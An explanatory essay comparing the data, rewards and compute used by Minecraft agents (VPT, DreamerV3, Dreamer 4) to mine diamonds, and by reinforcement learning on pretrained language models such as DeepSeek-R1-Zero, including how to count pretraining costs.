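Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Three projects trained agents to do it. OpenAI's VPT (2022) imitated web videos and then practised in the game. DreamerV3 (2023) started from random weights and trained its policy inside a world model that it learned as it played. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned its world model from recordings and never practised in the game. All three used intermediate rewards, but their compute is hard to compare because they played under different rules.

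### The chain of items

Minecraft generates a new world of blocks for each episode. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player can mine them only with an iron pickaxe, which takes a chain of other items to make. The table lists the chain and the rewards that VPT and DreamerV3 received for each item.

| Item | What the player needs | VPT's reward | DreamerV3's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Bare hands | 1 for 8 | 1 |
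| Planks | Logs | 1 for 20 | 1 |
| Stick | Planks | 1 for 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks, crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe | 1 for 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | Cobblestone, sticks, crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | Cobblestone, crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | Wooden pickaxe | 2 for 5 | — |
| Torch | Coal, sticks | 2 for 16 | — |
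| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 4 for 3 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace, fuel | 4 for 3 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots, sticks, crafting table | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 8 for 3, no limit | 1 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Diamonds, sticks, crafting table | 8 each, no limit | — |

An agent that acts at random will almost never collect a log, the first item it needs on the way to a diamond. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) note in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that an agent already facing a tree must attack it for 60 steps in a row to get one log. A policy that attacks on a random half of its steps succeeds with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and at 20 actions a second would take 3.7 billion years on average to get its first log. A policy that attacked on 95% of its steps would succeed about once in 22 attempts, so even a rough imitation of how people hold down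 a mouse button removes most of this obstacle.

Most of the rewards stop after a set number of items, so an agent can't earn them indefinitely by making planks. But they can still encourage actions that make later items harder to get. For example, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making the wooden pickaxe, which leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs to make the stone pickaxe.

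Neither VPT nor DreamerV3 reports a run with a reward for the diamond alone. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes such a test in Craftium, a faster game modelled on Minecraft. PPO made negligible progress with that reward, but it learned the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond when a pretrained model supplied a reward machine, which tracks the subgoals an agent has reached and rewards each new one.

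### VPT

Web videos show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of recordings to train an inverse-dynamics model, which takes 128 frames of video and infers the action in each frame. This is easier than choosing an action, because the input includes later frames. If a menu opens in the next frame, for example, the player probably pressed the inventory key. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained to imitate the same recordings.

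The team then gathered 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage, and labelled it with the model. A network trained to imitate this footage could chop down trees but made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Training it further to imitate 3,000 hours of footage from the opening minutes of new games raised its crafting-table output to 2.5 times the earlier rate. Finally, the agent practised in the game for 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, using a variant of PPO and the rewards in the table above.

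| Stage | Data | Hardware | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics model | 1,962 hours of recorded play | 32 A100s for 4 days | 128 |
| Imitation of web video | 70,000 hours | 720 V100s for about 9 days | 6,480 |
| Imitation of opening minutes | 3,000 hours | 16 A100s for about 2 days | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.8 billion steps | 80 GPUs and 56,719 processors for about 6 days | 480 |

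The 6,480 GPU-days were used to pretrain a network with 500 million parameters, which was too large for the reinforcement learning. The agent that found diamonds started from a version with half as many parameters, trained for half as many passes over the videos. Its pretraining probably took about a quarter of the compute, or 1,600 GPU-days, which is still more than three times what the reinforcement learning took.

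After all four stages, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected a diamond in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal reached these milestones 57%, 15% and 12% of the time. Baker and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning from other starting points.

| Starting point | Penalty for departing from the imitation policy | What the agent learned |
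|---|---|---|
| Random weights | — | Some sticks from breaking leaves, but no reliable way to get logs |
| Imitation of web video | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Imitation of web video, then opening minutes | Yes | The whole chain |
| Imitation of web video, then opening minutes | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

As with AlphaStar, imitation helped much less without a penalty to preserve what the network had learned from it. The network had been trained on video of people smelting iron, but it got no reward for that skill until it could make a furnace. Without the penalty, it probably lost such skills while it was learning to collect logs, and its progress stalled after 100,000 episodes.

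The agent that started with random weights made too little progress for a measurement of how much experience imitation saved. That agent's failure also depends on the controls. VPT agents use a mouse and keyboard like a human player, and have to drag items around a menu to craft anything. Part of what they learned from 70,000 hours of video was how to hold down a button and use menus, which a designer could instead build into the controls. Each result comes from a single training run.

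### DreamerV3

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent to find diamonds from a random start, without human data. They used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks and did not tune them for Minecraft. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

DreamerV3's world model compresses what the agent observes at each step, *x*ₜ, into a set of discrete codes, *z*ₜ. A recurrent network keeps a running summary, *h*ₜ, of everything so far:

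$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *a* is the action, and ẑₜ is the model's prediction of the codes without using the new observation. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual codes. The model also uses *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation. It simulates a step by using ẑₜ in place of *z*ₜ, so it needs no image.

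DreamerV3's policy trains only on imagined rollouts, which start from stored states and last 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second of play. That is too short to cover the path to a diamond, so the policy relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of everything after the rollout ends. The critic passes value back from later rewards, but discounting limits how far. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its value, and one 10,000 steps away for about 10⁻¹³ of its value. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The agent can therefore learn almost nothing about the early game from the diamond reward, and must learn it from the rewards for the 11 earlier milestones.

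Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and took 8.9 days on one A100, with 64 copies of the game running on other machines. All ten runs found at least one diamond, but at the end of training the agent found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

Hafner and colleagues gave three model-free agents the same rewards and number of steps as DreamerV3. Agents earned 1 point per milestone, with small adjustments for health. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA (an agent designed for training on many machines at once), 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Some of the model-free agents made iron pickaxes, but none found a diamond. The comparison shows that DreamerV3 is more sample-efficient in this game, but not that it needs less compute, because the results do not include the model-free agents' GPU time.

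World models probably have a better chance of saving compute in Minecraft than in Craftax-classic, where a model-free agent slightly outscored DreamerV3 in a million steps. Scientific American reports that imagining an action in Minecraft takes less computation than carrying it out, and a rough calculation supports this. DreamerV3 trains on 32 stored steps for every new one. If it starts a 15-step rollout from each, it imagines 480 steps per real step, or 48 billion in all. Dividing its 8.9 days of GPU time by that total gives about 16 microseconds per imagined step, including all updates. VPT's reinforcement learning used about 1.75 processor-seconds per real step, though some of that time may have been spent choosing actions or waiting. At these rates, running the game could easily have used more resources than the learning.

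Hafner and colleagues also tested what the network that encodes observations in DreamerV3 needs to learn from. On 14 tasks, they compared a version in which this network couldn't learn from rewards and values with one in which it couldn't learn from reconstructing its inputs. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which needs no rewards, so part of the training might be possible with recorded video. This fits the Atari results, where learning to predict helped agents with and without planning.

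A separate test on Crafter and a three-dimensional maze task compared models with 12 million to 400 million parameters. Larger models scored higher and needed fewer steps to reach a given score. But the largest model performs about 33 times as many operations per step as the smallest, so when the simulator is fast, it saves compute only if it needs less than 1/33 as many steps. More updates per step also reduced the number of steps needed, but used more compute.

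### Dreamer 4

A robot that practises for 1,400 hours may break itself or its surroundings long before it becomes competent. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore asked whether an agent could learn to find diamonds from recordings alone. They used 2,541 hours of recordings of OpenAI's paid players, which included video, actions and a log of events such as mining a block.

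The tokeniser, a network with 400 million parameters, compresses each frame into 256 tokens. During training, the researchers hid up to 90% of each image at random, and the network had to fill in the gaps. This made the world model's generated videos more consistent.

**Dynamics model.** A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. Like DIAMOND, it is a diffusion model. If *x*₀ is pure noise and *x*₁ is the real frame, a partly cleaned frame is

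$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

where τ runs from 0 to 1. Diffusion models typically take 64 or more small steps along this path, and each step takes a full pass through the network. This would be far too slow for reinforcement learning.

**Shortcut forcing.** Dreamer 4 learns to take larger steps. The network receives the step size *d* as an input. For the smallest steps, it learns from real frames. For a larger step, it first works out two steps of half the size, in directions *b*′ and *b*″, and then learns to cover the same distance in one:

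$$v_{target} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b' + b'')$$

The model learns each step size from the one below it, so four passes can do nearly as well as 64. It also learns to predict the clean frame instead of the direction towards it, which reduces the small errors that otherwise build up over a long video. With these and other changes, it generates 21 frames a second on one H100, compared with 0.8 for the design the researchers started from.

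People tested the model by trying to complete 16 short tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. They succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Practising inside recordings

Once the world model is trained, Dreamer 4 learns to imitate the recorded players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a furnace. It then practises these tasks in imagined rollouts that start from recorded scenes. This stage updates only the policy and the critic, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy. The agent looks for a diamond in the real game by following a fixed list of 25 instructions, from "mine log" to "mine diamond".

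The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model, no instructions | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
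| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, then practice in imagination (Dreamer 4) | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Training in imagination raised the success rate for making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. This is good evidence that an agent can improve on recorded behaviour without interacting with the real game. The evidence from diamonds is much weaker, because the 0.7% success rate represents only seven successful episodes.

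The other rows show larger gains. The list of instructions raised the success rate on the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%, so human knowledge of the order of steps was essential. Starting from the world model instead of random weights raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. The world model, which had learned to predict Minecraft, was also a better starting point than Gemma 3, a general vision-language model pretrained with substantially more data and compute.

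An agent that trains only in imagination cannot find out where its model is wrong. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out how much harm this can do. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε_rew on any step and the predicted next state by at most ε_dyn. Then a policy's real return *J* and imagined return Ĵ satisfy

$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{rew} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)}\,\varepsilon_{dyn}\right)$$

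where *L*_r, *L*_f and *L*_π measure how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy can respond to a small change. With Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, 1/(1 − γ) is 333, so a reward error of just 0.01 per step could change the return by 3.3. Random errors in the reward average out over many rollouts, but consistent ones do not.

This bound is a worst case, and in simple numerical tests the actual gap was typically about 65 times smaller. The bound also requires γ*L*_f(1 + *L*_π) to be below 1, which is doubtful in Minecraft, where one more hit can make a block disappear. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that, in practice, a fixed world model fails most often in situations that only the improved policy reaches. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play reduces this risk, but probably also limits how much the agent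 can improve.

### A hundred times less data

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say that Dreamer 4 outperforms VPT's imitation agent while using 100 times less data. They compare 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected, but VPT trained on only about 70,000 of those hours, so the ratio is about 28. The world model does not account for all of the saving. An agent that imitated the 2,541 hours from scratch, without a world model or instructions, made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes, while VPT's imitation agent never made one. The recordings include the players' true actions, and the researchers trained this agent only on the parts that led to useful items.

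The claim also doesn't cover compute. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips but give no total training time. They trained each version in their design tests for 48 hours, or about 12,300 TPU-hours on 256 chips. If the final model trained for at least as long, it used over 50 times as many accelerator-hours as DreamerV3's 214. VPT's main imitation stage took about 156,000 V100 GPU-hours, but a TPU v5p is several times as fast as a V100, so the two projects may have used similar amounts of compute.

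Imagined steps don't save compute here either. An H100 runs Dreamer 4's world model at 21 frames a second, about as fast as an ordinary computer runs Minecraft. Generating many rollouts at once would be more efficient, but the main benefit of imagined steps is that the agent can practise where real practice is unsafe or impossible.

Both projects found that most of the data doesn't need recorded actions. OpenAI's inverse-dynamics model was nearly as useful with 100 hours of labelled play as with 1,962. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained their world model on all the video but only 100 hours of actions. Those actions improved its accuracy 85% as much as the full set did on one measure of image quality, and just as much on another. World models could therefore learn from web video too, though Dreamer 4 did not.

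### The three recipes side by side

| | VPT, after reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of web video, 1,962 hours of recorded play | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| Steps in the real game | 16.8 billion | 100 million | None |
| Accelerators | About 2,260 GPU-days (estimate), plus 56,719 processors for 6 days | 8.9 GPU-days, plus processors for 64 games | 256 to 1,024 TPUs, total time unpublished |
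| Intermediate rewards | For each item, rising along the chain | 1 for each of 12 milestones | For each of 20 tasks, predicted by the model |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with one action to craft an item | Mouse and keyboard |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | — | 29.0% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Hafner and colleagues contrast VPT's use of 720 GPUs for nine days with DreamerV3's use of one GPU. But those 720 GPUs trained a larger network than the one that found diamonds. Using the smaller network's estimated pretraining instead lowers the ratio of VPT's GPU time to DreamerV3's from about 720 to about 250. Neither ratio measures how much compute the world model saved.

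DreamerV3 had a much easier version of the task than VPT. Blocks broke faster, so it didn't have to hold down the attack button for 60 steps. It could craft an item with a single action, and it received its inventory as a list of numbers instead of reading it from the screen. But its episodes ended when the player died, whereas VPT's player dropped everything and started again nearby. VPT found diamonds about 50 times as often, in a third of the time. Nobody has reported results for DreamerV3 with VPT's controls, or for VPT's randomly initialized agent with DreamerV3's.

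VPT and Dreamer 4 are easier to compare because both used a mouse and keyboard. VPT found a diamond in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes, while Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of its hour-long episodes. At VPT's rate, an hour of play (six episodes) would produce at least one diamond about 70% of the time. Practice in the real game was therefore far more effective than practice in a model of it, but it took about 230,000 hours of play.

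### Minecraft agents in 2026

More recent agents combine these methods with pretrained language models. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, paired a DreamerV3-style controller with a vision-language model that gives it instructions, such as what to collect next. To train the controller to follow instructions, they used another language model to generate descriptions of what the controller had done in parts of its past play. This added about 17% to the GPU-hours, excluding the vision-language model's pretraining and the compute it uses during play. On the diamond task and six others, the controller did better with instructions than without them, and better than a language model that chose every action itself.

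In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* reported that agents had finished the game by writing programs to control it. Finishing requires killing a dragon, which comes long after the first diamond. The session cost about $810. At $3 per GPU-hour, DreamerV3's training would have cost about $640, excluding the processors that ran the game. The totals are similar, but the $810 excludes all pretraining costs (φ is zero in the cost identity), and a program that moves the player is much easier to write than a sequence of mouse movements.

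Finding the diamond is still hard for language-model agents that can't see through rock. *EviCraft* (2026) tested several agents under two conditions, each with an hour of game time. When the agents could use information about all the terrain the game had loaded, 76% to 94% of runs reached a diamond. When they could use only what a player could perceive, 82% to 92% of runs made an iron pickaxe, but only 32% to 40% found a diamond. The typical run had made its iron pickaxe within 17 minutes, which left at least 43 minutes to search. Giving one agent two hours instead of one raised its success rate from 32% to 46%.

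## Reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model

VPT and AlphaStar first learned from recordings of the one game they would play. A large language model first learns to predict trillions of words on almost every subject, and its developers then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics and programming. An unusually well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reinforcement learning took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining.

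### Training on questions with checkable answers

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The company had pretrained this network on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected human ways of reasoning would limit the model's exploration.

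The rewards were verifiable, meaning a program could check each answer against fixed rules. The program compared the model's final answer with the known one for mathematics questions and ran the model's code on test cases for programming questions. The model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided a neural network grader because a policy can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

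In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. GRPO then gave answer *i* an advantage, which measures how its reward *r*ᵢ compares with the other rewards for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely. A small penalty kept the policy near a reference copy of the model, and DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

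Each token is an action, so these episodes are long. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, while a whole game of Dota 2 took OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps.

The model wrote about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

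The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek did not reward length, so the model presumably wrote more because longer reasoning led to correct answers more often. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, which suggests the old limit had constrained both.

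The run took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. That is 69 GPU-seconds per answer, including the updates. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so the reinforcement learning added 3.8% to the pretraining compute.

The share of arithmetic operations was probably smaller, because generating text uses a GPU less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes GPUs reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, 3.8% of the GPU-hours corresponds to 1.9% of the operations. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's earlier experiments with smaller models.

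### What a random start would need

A network with random weights and a 50,000-token vocabulary has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance (1 in 50,000¹⁰) of writing a given 10-token answer. If it had written R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, the chance of even one success would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹. GRPO can learn from a group of 16 answers only if at least one is right. The table shows how quickly the chance of at least one success rises as the starting policy improves.

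| Chance that one answer is right | Average attempts to the first success | Groups of 16 with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴⁷ (random network) | 10⁴⁷ | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 15.6% (R1-Zero's starting accuracy on the AIME) | 6.4 | 93% |

The last row treats all problems as equally hard, whereas a real model solves some almost every time and others almost never. The first row is too pessimistic for questions with many acceptable answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that knew only to put such a number in the right place would succeed once in a thousand attempts, though it would have learned even that from pretraining.

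For this kind of task, we can't say by what factor pretraining reduced the reinforcement learning needed, because nobody could finish the run without it. Researchers can instead compare better and worse starting points. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially.

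DeepSeek attributes the difference to the models' capacity, but the content of pretraining matters too. In another DeepSeek experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests different ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the smallest network, with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. At small budgets, extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker pretrained model. In larger models, more reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance of finding a right answer in 16 attempts, and the same compute could help more in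 pretraining. These proportions may not hold for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is over 30,000 times as large as the smallest network.

### Distillation into a smaller model

A model can also get its starting skill from another model that has already been through reinforcement learning. In distillation, a smaller "student" learns to imitate a stronger teacher's answers. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and another to imitate about 800,000 examples it had produced while making R1, a successor to R1-Zero with more readable output.

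| Test | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Distillation into the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every test and almost certainly took far less compute. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so training on them for three passes takes around 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or some 2,800 H800 GPU-hours at a quarter of peak speed. Creating the examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The reinforcement-learning run had to generate about 5 million answers.

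But distillation requires a trained teacher. R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of pretraining, including the 5,000 for the examples. Divided among the six models DeepSeek distilled, that is about 25,000 GPU-hours each. The student also benefited from a teacher with 21 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation is a better way to learn than reward. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

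### Many attempts by the base model

Reinforcement learning may need so little compute because the base model could already solve most of the problems, but unreliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

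| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate for a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several families of models, in programming and in questions about images. In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, and the base model also solved all 19. The choice among six reinforcement-learning algorithms made little difference.

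They argue that pretraining both makes exploration possible and limits it. Almost any answer far from what the base model would write is nonsense and gets no reward, so training makes the model more likely to give the successful answers it already produces. A distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as solutions on the AIME, where random guesses from 0 to 999 would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed guessable problems, then read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest ones. The base model had reasoned soundly on five of the six problems they checked. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

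In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. They applied this measure to a 32-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning, that Yue and colleagues had also tested. When only final answers were judged, the base model overtook the trained model given enough attempts. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

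Wen and colleagues also show why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a fraction *p* of the answers contain sound reasoning, the average advantages in a large group are

$$A_{sound} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{faulty} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

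where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound reasoning has an average advantage of 1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning without ever checking it. However, the argument assumes that the model already produces some sound reasoning. It explains how training makes good reasoning more common, but not how a model could discover a method it never uses.

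### When training goes beyond the base model

GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model always fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled up to 768 answers per problem to find the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then ran ordinary GRPO.

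Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability probably came largely from the teacher, and reinforcement learning then made it more reliable. The search for suitable problems also takes a lot of compute, whereas R1-Zero's entire training run used only about 26 answers per question.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model further when it already has several strategies to choose from. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares models first taught to reason forwards from the facts, backwards from the goal, or both. It reports that during reinforcement learning, models with a single strategy levelled off at 50% to 60% on longer problems, and hardly improved on problems that suited the other strategy. A model taught both did better and learned which one suited each problem, but it did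 not invent a new strategy.

The length of training also matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model solved each at least once in 64 attempts, so training had only made success more likely. But the paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. Epoch AI argues that enough reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks that its base model could not do in any number of attempts.

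The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reconciles many of these results by considering how close a task is to what the base model can do. If the model often succeeds, training mostly makes it more consistent. Near the limit of its ability, training may produce new behaviour. If it never succeeds, these algorithms cannot make progress. The small increase in compute for R1-Zero is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed for tasks that its base model could not do at all.

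### Learning to reason before learning language

If pretraining confines exploration, a model might eventually reason better without it. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose training a network by reward from random weights and teaching it language afterwards. They accept that this is infeasible with a full vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, so they would start with synthetic tasks, such as logic games, that use only a few symbols. With ten symbols, a random network finds a given five-symbol answer about once in 100,000 attempts, few enough to be practical. They would then make the tasks harder and the vocabulary larger. To move to language, they would keep the network's middle layers and retrain those that handle input and output.

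Han and colleagues did not train such a model; their closest experiment used Go on a small 9×9 board. An agent that learned only from reward won every game against an agent that imitated top human players. It also beat agents that first imitated people and then learned from reward with a penalty for departing from human play, winning 66% of games when the penalty's weight was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5.

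The difference between those two win rates suggests that the penalty caused much of the harm. Han and colleagues agree that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same policy. They argue that language models need such a penalty because, without one, the models drift into gibberish that still earns reward. But Yue and colleagues trained their model without a penalty, and its accuracy rose. A similar penalty helped AlphaStar considerably. Go, like Dota 2, suits training from a random start because every finished game has a winner.

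In a second experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick out which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. The base model scored 89% on new questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. When they first trained the model to imitate answers without reasoning, it scored 80% after reinforcement learning, even though it got every training question right. Both versions started from a pretrained model, so the result is evidence against training on answers without reasoning, but little evidence about pretraining itself.

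Finally, they tested six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1 did by far the best in the harder language, where it copied text correctly 95% of the time but sorted a list correctly only 1% of the time. o1 had gone through extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, so its lead suggests that this usual order of training can teach some transferable reasoning.

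Han and colleagues acknowledge that gathering experience during training takes a lot of compute and might become infeasible for large models. They also leave open which synthetic tasks to use and whether the resulting skills would transfer to language.

### How much pretraining to charge

In the cost identity, φ is the share of pretraining counted toward a run. The choice of φ changes R1-Zero's total by a factor of 28. The figures below include the 119,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to prepare the base model for longer texts.

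| Pretraining charged | GPU-hours of pretraining | Total GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,783,000 | 2,884,000 | 3.5% |
| A tenth | 278,000 | 379,000 | 27% |
| None | 0 | 101,000 | 100% |

Whether to count pretraining compute depends on the decision. Compute already used for pretraining is irrelevant to whether to train DeepSeek-V3-Base further. But anyone who asks whether pretraining is worthwhile, as Han and colleagues do, should count all of it toward the first model and then consider how many other models will use it.

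Many models can share one pretraining run. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of OpenAI's flagship models came from a single pretraining run.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes pretraining compute in one chart of its results and subtracts it in another. All its runs share the same 20 billion tokens of pretraining, so subtracting that compute never changes which of two runs used less, but it can greatly change the ratio between them. For example, if two runs use 10 and 20 units of compute after 100 units of shared pretraining, the second uses twice as much as the first if pretraining is excluded, but only 9% more if it is included.

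### Reinforcement learning's share in newer models

Reinforcement learning appears to take a much larger share of compute than it did for R1-Zero. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that one complete training pipeline used about 1.4 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 17% of the total, excluding the compute used to generate training data in advance. The paper predicts that this share will keep growing as models write longer answers and take more actions per task. It notes that almost all environmental reporting covers only pretraining, which makes it hard to find comparable figures for the largest laboratories.

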